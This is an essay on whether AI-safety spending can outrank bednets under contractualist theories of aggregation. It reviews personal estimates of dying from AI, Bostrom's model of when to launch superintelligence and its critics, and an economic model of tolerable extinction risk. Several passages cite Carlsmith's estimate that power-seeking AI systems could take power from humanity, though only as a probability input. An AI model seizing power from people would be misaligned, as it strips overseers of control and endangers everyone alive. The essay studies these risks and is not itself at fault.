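Francis argues that if the rescuer should save the 800, it must be because each New Yorker's complaint about a one-in-10,000 risk counts against Ted's certain death. A complaint's relevance doesn't depend on whether other people have complaints too, so it would still count if only one New Yorker were in the lottery. Its relevance also doesn't depend on whether the other New Yorkers would die at the same moment, so it counts when a single disaster threatens them all. Francis concludes that even a small risk of a harm always counts against the certainty of the same harm.

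He also appeals to the idea that a complaint is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to cite it when justifying a choice to the person with the stronger complaint. It would be disrespectful to tell the Texans that they must die so that others can avoid headaches, but it does not seem disrespectful to tell them that eight million people might otherwise have died, even if the choice is a mistake. Voorhoeve's test gives Francis less support. Under that test, a complaint counts only if the person who has it may put her own need first, so a New Yorker's complaint fails if she may not let a Texan die to escape a one-in-10,000 risk.

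His conclusion is puzzling at first, because Bill's tiny risk of death could not stop broken fingers from counting, yet an equally tiny risk is supposed to still count when weighed against a certain death. Francis explains this by distinguishing three things "the strength of a complaint" can mean.

| Kind of strength | What it decides | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | How much the complaint adds to the total on its side | The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability |
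| Relevance-retaining | Whether the complaint still counts when a stronger one opposes it | The worst harm the person might suffer, however improbable |
| Irrelevance-making | Whether the complaint can stop weaker ones from counting | The expected loss |

He calls the resulting theory the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View. It works in three steps:

1. Give each person a complaint based on her own prospects, with all three kinds of strength.
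2. Compare the worst harm behind each complaint with the largest expected loss that any one person on the other side faces. Discard the complaint if the harm is too small by comparison.
3. Add up the expected losses behind the remaining complaints on each side, and choose the option that satisfies the larger total.

In Deaths vs Risks of Death, each New Yorker's worst harm is death, so all eight million complaints pass the second step and together outweigh the Texans'. When Ted holds 99 million lottery tickets, his expected loss is almost a whole life, which is large enough to exclude the broken fingers. If instead each ticket holder has a one-in-100-million risk, nobody's expected loss is large enough to exclude the broken fingers.

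The theory also avoids the objection in Curran's example of a flight path over a remote island, which she used to argue against counting a possible death in full. The islander's complaint would count, but his expected loss would be far too small to exclude the passengers' convenience, so the airline could use the route.

### What the theory has to accept

Suppose someone will kill one randomly chosen Californian, everyone in Texas will have a migraine, and we can prevent either the killing or the migraines. If there are enough Texans, Francis's theory favours preventing the migraines. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so nobody's complaint is strong enough to exclude the migraines from consideration, and together they may outweigh one life. Joe Horton, another philosopher, thinks any form of limited aggregation with this result is inadequate, because it would be bizarre to save a named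 person however many migraines we could prevent instead, but let an unnamed person die.

Francis answers with the example of in-flight entertainment. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making screens for aircraft causes between 100 and 330 of these deaths a year, though he stresses that the true figure may be quite different. It is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. If production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. This contrast suggests that people treat known and unknown victims differently. But they may tolerate the pollution partly because they haven't been told about the deaths, in which case their tolerance is weak evidence for a moral principle.

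Francis also considers a problem about how to describe the people at risk. A virus will kill Superman and seriously harm everyone else in a city, though not quite seriously enough for their complaints to count against a certain death. The rescuer knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne and thinks the two equally likely. If we list people by their legal names, two men each have a 50 per cent risk of death, and the other people's harms count. If we list Superman as Superman, he is certain to die, and the other harms do not count. Francis proposes that when everyone has the same information as the rescuer, we should use each person's estimate of her own risk. He leaves open what to do when the victims know more, as Superman does. The problem is less serious for AI if the feared catastrophe would kill everybody, because every way of listing people then gives the same result.

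Steuwer had earlier considered the idea that a tiny risk of death always matters because death is so serious, and he raised a problem that also applies to Francis's theory. A rescuer can save only one of two dying patients. Saving one requires an ambulance, which creates a minute risk of killing a bystander. If that risk counts, the rescuer has to save the other patient. The patient who needs the ambulance then loses any chance of rescue because of a danger that people accept every day. Francis could say that the risk is a reason to choose the other patient when nothing else separates them, but most people would probably think it fairer to toss a coin.

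### Repairing the ex post rule

Someone who dislikes this approach could try to improve the ex post rule, which in its usual form gives too little weight to disasters that would kill many people at once. A more promising version lists the possible outcomes, assigns each person the complaint she would have in each, and adds up the complaints, discounted by their probability. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that this version faces a dilemma about which complaints to compare.

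In his cases, Anne is a miner trapped underground, and the money for her rescue could instead relieve a great many sore throats. Suppose Anne is almost certainly alive, and we compare complaints only within the same possible outcome. In the unlikely outcome where she is already dead, nothing competes with the sore throats, so they enter the total, and enough of them outweigh Anne. Since no rescue is ever certain to succeed, limited aggregation would hardly ever protect anyone in practice.

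Suppose we compare complaints across all the outcomes. If we do this before discounting for probability, even a minute chance that Anne is alive excludes everyone else's chronic pain from consideration. If we discount first, victims we can't identify lose out. Steuwer imagines a sinking ship with 10,000 people aboard and an even chance that exactly one is still alive. Each person's complaint is discounted to reflect a one-in-20,000 chance of rescue, which makes it too weak to exclude small benefits to a large crowd. If we knew which passenger had the even chance of being alive, that person's complaint would be strong enough to exclude those benefits.

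Steuwer takes the dilemma as support for the ex ante approach. Francis's theory, which is also based on each person's prospects, gives sensible answers about Anne. Her expected loss is large enough to exclude the sore throats when she is almost certainly alive, and too small to exclude chronic pain when she is almost certainly dead. But on the sinking ship, Francis's theory gives the answer that Steuwer counts against the ex post rule, because no passenger's expected loss is large.

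The version that compares complaints only within an outcome would support Francis's view about AI, because everyone alive has a complaint about death in the outcome where a catastrophe strikes, and all of these complaints count toward the total. But both philosophers reject this version, and Anne's sore-throat case is a good reason to do so.

### Eight billion small complaints

Suppose that a sum of money would buy nets for 200,000 children and lower each child's risk of death by one in 200, saving 1,000 lives on average. The same sum, spent on AI safety, would lower the risk of death of all eight billion people alive by some smaller amount. On Francis's theory, the two gifts rank equally when the safety work also prevents 1,000 deaths on average. To do that, it must lower each person's risk by 1,000 in eight billion, or one in eight million.

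The usual ex ante rule sets a much higher bar. Suppose that under limited aggregation a complaint counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the one opposing it. Each child's complaint concerns a one-in-200 chance, so the safety work would have to lower everyone's risk by at least one in 2,000, which is 4,000 times as much as Francis requires. A programme that lowered everyone's risk by one in a million would fall far short. It would save 8,000 lives on average, though, and on Francis's theory it would easily outrank the nets.

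On Francis's theory, though not under the ex ante rule, the reduction in AI risk must be larger to outrank a larger order of nets. Spending ten times as much on nets saves 10,000 children instead of 1,000, so the break-even reduction rises to one in 800,000. If ten times the money also buys ten times the reduction in AI risk, the ranking stays the same. It depends on the cost of each death averted, whether the donor is a government or a private person.

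The overall probability of an AI catastrophe matters only because it limits how much risk there is to remove. If each person faces a 10 per cent risk, a reduction of one in eight million removes one part in 800,000 of it. If the risk is only one in 1,000, the same reduction removes one part in 8,000, which is harder to achieve but worth just as much. It also makes no difference that an AI catastrophe would kill people together, although Curran thinks that such shared risks greatly weaken ex post complaints.

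These figures treat all deaths as equal, but Francis adds up expected losses of wellbeing. If a child who dies of malaria loses sixty years of life and the average victim of an AI catastrophe would lose forty, the break-even reduction rises by half, to about one in 5.3 million.

For this choice, Francis's theory comes very close to full aggregation. A child with a one-in-200 risk of losing sixty years of life has an expected loss of only about three and a half months, and only much smaller harms would be too trivial to count against it. Limited aggregation therefore gives the children who might receive nets little of the protection it gives a person facing certain death. If a child were certain to die, her complaint could exclude headaches, but it still could not exclude anyone's risk of death.

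The theory counts every risk, however small. This has modest effects among people now alive, because a one-in-eight-billion chance of saving all of them is worth only as much as saving one life. But Curran mentions an estimate that at least a quadrillion people are still to come. If they had complaints as good as those of the living, the same chance of saving them would be worth as much as saving 125,000 lives.

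A recent argument about the ex post rule gives a reason to treat people now alive differently from future people. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines having to either fire a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at someone, or destroy a sealed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box. If it is empty, there is nobody inside who is owed a justification, and firing the revolver would have endangered a real person for nobody's sake. The argument seems to require the same choice even if the box might hold 100 people, which Zameska admits looks extremely implausible. People now alive are like the person facing the revolver, whether the danger to them is AI or malaria, and future people are like the possible occupant of the box.

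## The case that AI is already a leading cause of early death for the young

Rethink Priorities conceded that work on AI could outrank bednets if AI were likely enough to kill people now alive. Several people who worry about AI have tried to work out their own exposure, and the simplest calculation is in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2022), a forum post whose author used the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist. (X-risk is short for existential risk.)

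The author, a 23-year-old man living in the UK, put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within thirty years at 3.7 per cent and his chance of dying from anything else in that time at 5.3 per cent. By these estimates, if he died before his mid-fifties, there was a 41 per cent chance that AI would be the cause. He added that no ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of non-AI deaths, so AI was nearly three times as likely to kill him young as the most common disease or accident.

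As his pseudonym suggests, he objected to treating AI safety as a cause for longtermists. He thought that anyone who accepted common forecasts about AI had reason to fear for themselves and their families, whatever they believed about future generations.

### How he reached 3.7 per cent

The calculation has three inputs. The first, the ordinary death rate, is easy to check. A life table shows how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age if death rates stayed as they are. In the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2020 to 2022, 99,123 boys reach 23 and 93,976 reach 53, so 5.2 per cent of the 23-year-olds would die before 53, very close to his figure of 5.3 per cent.

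The second input is the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in each year. AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He took these chances from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His results imply a chance of about 47 per cent that AGI arrives by 2052. Cotra had in fact forecast when somebody could afford to train such a system, which might be some years before anyone did.

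The third input is the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe, which he put at 7.9 per cent whatever the year. The figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out a six-step argument that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Their product is about 5 per cent. The first step is that people become able to build such systems, and leaving it out gives 7.9 per cent. Multiplying 47 per cent by 7.9 per cent gives 3.7 per cent.

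The third input is the weakest, because an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense need not kill anyone. He defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and he allows that AI systems might gain control largely by peaceful means. On his own assumptions, then, 7.9 per cent is too high as an estimate of deaths. But two months before the post appeared, he had raised his overall estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10. If he left the first step at 65 per cent, the other five steps together would now come to at least 15 per cent, and the young man's risk from AI would be about 7 per cent, more than his risk from all other causes together. If about half of these catastrophes killed nearly everyone, the two corrections would roughly cancel out.

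*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) also moved Cotra's median date from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a chance of about 60 per cent by 2050. With Carlsmith's original 7.9 per cent, that raises the young man's risk to nearly 5 per cent. His own guesses, a median date of 2040 and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, imply at least a one-in-eight chance that AI kills him by the age of 41, compared with less than 2 per cent for all other causes. He warned, though, that all such numbers might be much too high, because almost everyone who had studied the question seriously was already inclined to worry about it.

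He also left other catastrophes out of the comparison. A commenter suggested a 0.39 per cent chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50 per cent chance that a person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years that comes to nearly 6 per cent, more than the figure for AI. The author had not expected the risk from nuclear war to be close to that from ordinary causes of death, and he added a caveat to the post. On his inputs, AI could still be a leading cause of early death, but the claim in his title that it was the most likely one also depends on a low estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

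### Objections to the spreadsheet

The commenter nostalgebraist found a mistake in the arithmetic. The author had reduced each year's ordinary risk of death by the chance that he would already be dead, but he hadn't done the same for AI. Some of his 3.7 per cent therefore came from futures in which something else had killed him before AGI arrived. He replied that he had copied the yearly probabilities from Cotra's spreadsheet, and that the numbers were too small for the error to matter much. The first part of this reply doesn't address the mistake, because he still needed to multiply those probabilities by his own chance of surviving until each year.

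The second part is correct for someone of his age. Cotra's 2020 figures put the chance of AGI at roughly 5 per cent by 2028, 11 per cent by 2032 and 17 per cent by 2036. If the chance then rises steadily to 47 per cent by 2052, multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance that a man of 23 is still alive then lowers his risk from 3.7 per cent to 3.6.

nostalgebraist's main objection was that the 41 per cent shouldn't motivate anyone. Dying young is unlikely even if the forecasts are right, and people who die young naturally die of the things that kill young people. One could show in the same way that a young person should worry about buses and forget about Alzheimer's disease. The statistic would be a good guide to action only for someone who placed no value on living past 2052.

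The author largely agreed. He did not think it made sense to work on AI safety for purely selfish reasons, mainly because one person can do little about the danger. But he maintained that an early death is much worse than a late one. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas a young man who avoids being hit by a bus probably has sixty years left. This is a good reason to count the years a person would lose, but not to count only deaths before a particular date, and the 41 per cent depends heavily on that date. Over a whole lifetime everybody dies of something, and on these inputs AI's share of deaths could not exceed 7.9 per cent.

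Another commenter objected to dividing a speculative number by a well-measured one. If the estimate for AI could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, its share of the young man's risk could be anywhere from 6 to 87 per cent. The author answered that the ordinary death rates were uncertain too, since they assume that medicine will not improve, and that an uncertain estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Someone who has to choose now must work with a single averaged probability, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in the 41 per cent figure, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

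### AI's share of deaths at other ages

The mistake that nostalgebraist found makes a large difference for a man of 70. In *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021 to 2023, only about 1 per cent of men aged 70 reach 100, so about 99 per cent die of ordinary causes within thirty years. Adding the uncorrected 3.7 per cent for AI would put his chance of dying at nearly 103 per cent, which is impossible.

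The corrected figures below use the same three inputs for men of four ages. They assume that any catastrophe would kill everyone and would happen as soon as AGI arrives.

| Age in 2022 | Chance of dying from AI by 2052 | Chance of dying from anything else by 2052 | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3.6% | 5.1% | 42% |
| 40 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 16% |
| 55 | 2.9% | 55.8% | 5% |
| 70 | 1.6% | 97.4% | 1.6% |

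Between 23 and 70, AI's share of the total risk of death falls by a factor of about 26, mainly because old people die of many other things. Exposure falls by only a little more than half. A man of 40 has almost the same exposure as a man of 23, although AI's share of his risk is less than half as large. Women die less often than men in early adulthood, so a woman of 23 has only about a 3 per cent chance of dying from something else by 2052, and AI's share of her risk is about 55 per cent. That share does not give her a stronger complaint about AI than a man her age has, because their exposure is almost the same.

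The relevant column for ranking AI safety and nets is therefore the chance of dying from AI. A 23-year-old's complaint about AI can be a little over twice as strong as a 70-year-old's, before accounting for the years each would lose.

### A model with a much higher risk

In 2023 another pseudonymous writer, an American born in 2001, published a model of how long a person will live. In the model, people die at the rates in official US tables until AGI arrives. The arrival date comes from forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, and its median is 2034. The chance of surviving AGI is the writer's own estimate, which starts low and rises to 98 per cent if AGI takes long enough to arrive. If people survive, there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI eventually solves ageing, after an average of five years.

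The writer ran many random simulations of this model and found the following chances for someone born in 2001:

- 10 per cent: death before AGI arrives
- 35 per cent: death from AGI
- 11 per cent: survival of AGI, then death because nobody ever solves ageing
- 1 per cent: survival of AGI, then death before the solution comes
- 43 per cent: survival until ageing is solved

This risk of death from AI is more than nine times the 3.7 per cent in the 2022 post. The later model gives the person a 90 per cent chance of living to see AGI, about twice the earlier chance that AGI would arrive by 2052. It gives those who see AGI a 39 per cent chance of dying from it, about five times Carlsmith's 7.9 per cent. Most of the difference therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be, and the rest from dates and the length of time considered.

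In the model, too, people born earlier are more likely to die before AGI arrives. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes are dying from AGI and living to see ageing solved. The writer also tried more conventional assumptions, tripling the waiting times and setting the chance of death at 15 per cent for AGI in 2023, falling to 1 per cent by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then drops to between 1 and 4 per cent for most people.

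A commenter called the five-year estimate for solving ageing extremely wild, partly because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age. This is a serious reason to doubt the 43 per cent figure, but it does not affect the 35 per cent figure, because in the model anyone AGI kills dies before work on ageing begins.

### One chance in ten within two years

Some recent personal estimates of short-term risk are higher still. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who works on an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, explains why his family gave away 81 per cent of its income in 2025. He put about 10 per cent on things going so badly by 2028 that neither he nor his readers would be there for his next update, though he told readers not to put much weight on the number.

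One reader replied that the figure was far too high. The reader pointed out that about 99.3 per cent of American men who turn 40 live to 42, so a 10 per cent risk from AI would make up about 95 per cent of Kaufman's risk of dying in the next two years (93 per cent with exactly these numbers). Kaufman accepted that implication and thought AI's share of his own risk was slightly higher, because he takes no drugs and seldom drives.

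The two disagreed mostly about timing. Kaufman, answering off the cuff, gave himself a 25 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe by 2040, with 10 points of that before mid-2028 and another 10 between then and mid-2030. He thought much of the danger came from AI moving too fast for anyone to build defences. The reader was unsure whether the risk by 2040 was nearer 10 or 70 per cent, but expected only about a hundredth of it to come before mid-2028, or between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. Even at that level, AI would account for between an eighth and a half of a 40-year-old's risk of death over the two years to mid-2028.

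If the danger were as near as Kaufman fears, age would matter much less. A British man of 70 has about a 4 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes within two years, so a 10 per cent risk from AI in that time would be about 70 per cent of his total risk of death. Even at 80, it would be nearly half.

Carlsmith's estimate covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, whereas Kaufman expected biological attacks to make up much of the early risk, along with drones, toxins and a collapse of food supplies. Someone who shares Kaufman's fears might have a stronger complaint against a donor who neglected pandemic defences than against one who neglected research on controlling AI.

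### What exposure leaves out

If these forecasts are right, a young person's chance of dying from AI is between a few per cent and about a third, which is much too large to dismiss as remote. But none of these calculations includes how much a donation would lower that chance. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist compared AI safety with climate change, where the danger to each person may be considerable but one person's effect on it is tiny.

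The 2023 model came with a guess that living healthily and avoiding danger might raise someone's chance of surviving until AGI by about one percentage point, while working on AI safety might lower the chance of death from AGI by at least a few millionths. For the person doing the work, healthy living therefore improves their own odds thousands of times more. Safety work looks better only when one counts its effect on everybody else, and the four views of aggregation differ on whether those effects add up.

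A large programme could reduce the risk more than one person could. If it removed a tenth of the risk in the 2022 calculation, a man of 23 would have about a 1 in 275 chance of being saved by it, and a man of 70 about 1 in 640. If it removed only a ten-thousandth, the younger man's chance would be about 1 in 275,000.

The calculations also leave out everyone else's complaints. The children who might sleep under donated nets face much the same danger from AI as the man of 23, and they also face malaria, so his exposure alone can't show that his claim on the money is better than theirs. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist did not think it could, and doubted that AI safety was obviously the most important cause for someone who counted only people now alive, because that also depends on how much the work achieves for its cost.

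## The case that delaying AI also costs lives, above all old ones

In the 2023 simulation, someone born in 2001 had a 35 per cent chance of dying from AI and a 43 per cent chance of living until AI solves ageing. Anyone who hopes to live that long has a reason to want AI soon, and people with few years left have the strongest reason. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes this reason in a model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

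His earlier work did much to persuade people that advanced AI might end humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously. But he thinks people are wrong to treat a world without superintelligence as safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would soon die of the disease without it. He considers only people who already exist, and says his results do not by themselves support any policy.

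### When a launch lengthens lives

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching now or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and half of all people are younger than about 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

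Let x be the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone. A launch then gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If AI instead cures some diseases but does not affect ageing, so that people gain only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk falls to one in three. In both cases this limit is one minus the ratio of the value of never launching to the value of a successful launch. The 97 per cent figure therefore comes entirely from the assumption that a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as never launching.

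### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the systems safer, which is less extreme than never launching. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by five points, to 45 per cent. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying from other causes during that year. Those who die lose the long life only if the launch would have gone well, which happens about half the time, so the delay lowers each person's chance of a long life by between one and one and a half points. This is less than the five points gained, so waiting is clearly worth it.

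Each further year buys less safety, because a tenth of a smaller risk is a smaller gain, and it costs more, because a successful launch has become likelier. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work shrinks the risk. In the example m₀ is 0.025, m₁ is 0.0007 and r is about 0.105, so p is about 19 per cent. The risk reaches that level after 9.4 years.

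A short wait is best when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If it removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, waiting reduces the risk so little that an immediate launch is best even at a 50 per cent risk. If it removes 90 per cent a year, people need to wait only 1.7 years.

These results assume that a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year. Many economists would value later years less, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The 1,400 years are then worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 about 18, so the highest tolerable risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which raises the highest tolerable risk again.

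His last change makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before. Few people with forty years left would accept a coin toss between dying now and living eighty more years, which suggests that they value the first forty years more than the next forty. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a person's discounted years multiplies their value by only about 1.67. The table applies his formulas to each set of assumptions.

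| Assumptions about a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|
| People live 1,400 more years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| People live 60 more years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
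| The same, with diminishing returns as well | 61% | 8.4 years |

The threshold moves a great deal and the wait moves less, except when AI adds only 20 years.

Bostrom also expects safety to improve unevenly, with a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to test, because they can learn most then, followed by diminishing returns. A pause of a few months or years at that point would improve safety far more than the same pause earlier. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and then hesitating before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that a badly made pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

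### Who can afford to wait

Waiting is more dangerous for some people than an average suggests. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they may not survive the wait. Poor and miserable people also have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain. He argues that the best date moves earlier still if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, though some of the four accounts he considers of how lifespan affects priority would move it later.

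His formula gives very different best waiting times for different people. Someone expected to live ten more years has roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that person's best wait is about four months. A woman of 22 already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year and can wait decades for the risk to fall.

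The model also overstates the harm of waiting for humanity as a whole, because it uses a single death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, a little higher than that of a British man of 70. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. With a rate of 0.8 per cent in the formula, the best wait in the main example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right answer lies between the two.

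### Complaints against delay

The cost of delay gives nobody a complaint against safety research that does not hold AI back. Such research can even bring the launch forward. If it removed half of the risk each year instead of a tenth, people in the main example could launch after 3.9 years at a risk of about 3 per cent, instead of after 9.4 years at 19 per cent. The old would gain from the earlier date, and everyone would gain from the lower risk. A donor who pays for this research may still have to justify it to a child who needed a bed net, but not to the old.

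A campaign to pause AI could work against the interests of old people, who may die before the pause ends. Suppose that a one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 18, and that everyone who survives the launch will live for centuries. Without the pause, each person alive at the launch has an 80 per cent chance of this long life. With it, a woman in her late eighties who has a 10 per cent chance of dying during the year would have a 74 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.82), a loss of six points. A woman of 22 would gain nearly two. The pause is bad for anyone whose chance of dying within the year is above about 2.4 per cent, a level British men reach somewhat after the age of 70.

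The four views of aggregation disagree here too. At the actual death rate, the pause would raise the average person's chance of a long life by about 1.4 percentage points, which means about 110 million more people out of eight billion would be expected to live long lives, so full aggregation supports it. Non-aggregation, applied ex ante, opposes it, because the older woman would lose three times as much as the younger one would gain. Limited aggregation supports the pause if a complaint a third as strong as the strongest one counts.

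A patient who will die within the year is a harder case for limited aggregation. The pause would take away this patient's whole 80 per cent chance, and the younger woman's two points are a fortieth of that. If a complaint must be at least a tenth as strong to count, the complaints of billions of young people are excluded, and those of a few dying patients are enough to rule out any delay. This result is hard to accept, but it depends on AI curing people as soon as it arrives. In the 2023 simulation, AI took an average of five years to solve ageing. If it took that long, the dying patient would miss the cure with or without the pause, and so would have no complaint against the pause.

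The older woman's complaint is fragile for the same reason. It assumes that the cure would come in time, that she could get it, and that AI would lengthen life enormously. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the pause would shorten her life by about one year on average and lengthen the life of the woman of 22 by about two, so the younger woman would have the stronger complaint. A donor also has little influence. If a grant has one chance in 1,000 of bringing about the pause, the complaints for and against the grant both shrink a thousandfold.

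### The critics

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. His first objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after years of emphasising the vast numbers who might live later. He suspects that this restriction will let Bostrom defend a reckless conclusion and then disown it as a mere calculation. The objection to counting only living people has force against using Bostrom's paper to guide policy, but less against using it to compare complaints, since living people's complaints are the least in doubt.

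Häggström also objects that the model measures wellbeing and ignores what people want. He thinks few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He may be right, but he offers no survey, and people answer such questions badly when the prize seems absurd. Bostrom does consider that the old may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake. He answers that the young care about their parents too, so these feelings may roughly cancel out. His answer leaves out people who simply want humanity to continue.

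The objection that best fits a theory of complaints is about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The surgery comparison is weak here because a heart patient chooses her own operation, while launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including the woman of 22, who has no fatal illness needing urgent treatment. Delay would withhold a cure from the old woman, but a failed launch would kill people who could have lived on, and many philosophers think killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save them.

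On LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one reader objected to a footnote that allows his risk figure to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. The reader imagined a lottery that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, as it does with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone, yet almost everyone would find the lottery monstrous. Unlike that risk, the lottery would also be certain to leave survivors to carry on the human race. Bostrom replied that his threshold marks where life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to mark an acceptable risk. He added that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

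The lottery is a serious problem for the ex ante rule. If complaints depend only on expected years of life, nobody can complain about a lottery that raises everyone's life expectancy by two years. Under the ex post rule, each person the lottery kills at least has a complaint about a certain death.

The reader who imagined the lottery also considered people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is about nine years, which leaves a risk of 32 per cent. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could wait nearly 22 years, which would halve the remaining risk to 16 per cent.

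Other readers complained that the model gives too little weight to ways of extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that these would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent, he says, they might sensibly wait 50 years, with about as many deaths as a ten-year wait would bring today. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and that estimate is needed to judge an old person's complaint against delay.

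### From 97 per cent to 0.28 per cent

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) reach a nearly opposite answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a benevolent planner must decide whether humanity should develop AI that can do all valuable work. If all goes well, economic growth rises from 1.75 per cent a year to 30 per cent. If the AI has the wrong goals, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner chooses to develop the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, or about 1 in 360.

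Both models set the highest tolerable risk at one minus the ratio of the value of going without AI to the value of success. Success is worth 35 times as much as going without AI for Bostrom's average person, but only 1.0028 times as much for the planner, who therefore has almost nothing to gain by taking the risk.

Most of this difference comes from the assumed benefits of successful AI. Growiec and Prettner's AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, and they acknowledge that lower mortality would favour the gamble. The papers also make different assumptions about a world without AI, in which Bostrom's people die within decades, whereas Growiec and Prettner's planner looks after a humanity that lasts for ever. If extinction were certain to follow AI eventually, the planner would accept AI only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With ordinary lifespans, an extinction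 150 years from now would kill nobody alive today, so the planner's refusal to accept AI in that case must rest on the interests of people not yet born.

The planner also gains little from extra wealth. In the 0.28 per cent case the value of consumption has a ceiling, and the results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero. People today would then already have about 99.5 per cent of the maximum value of life, and unlimited wealth could add only the remaining half per cent. If present consumption were 100 times the subsistence level, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 6 per cent.

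Their answer changes even more with the planner's aversion to risk, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. The 0.28 per cent figure assumes an aversion of 1.5. At 1, where the value of consumption has no ceiling, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent, and at 0.7 any risk short of certain extinction. At 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000.

Someone who, like the planner, places little value on extra wealth could still accept a large risk for a longer life. For a person with 40 years left, under the planner's 3 per cent discount and aversion of 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.28 per cent to about 44 per cent if success extends life to 1,400 years. Almost all of that increase comes from the extra years. Without the discount, the threshold returns to about 97 per cent. Whether AI would lengthen lives that much, and whether such distant years deserve full weight, therefore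 matter more here than any disagreement about money.

Bostrom's starting point is better for assessing a living person's complaint, because she will eventually die even if nobody builds superintelligence. But his most striking number also depends on her valuing her thousandth year as much as her next one, and on her being sure that the cure will reach her.

Growiec and Prettner find that even a planner willing to gamble, with a risk aversion of 1, would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

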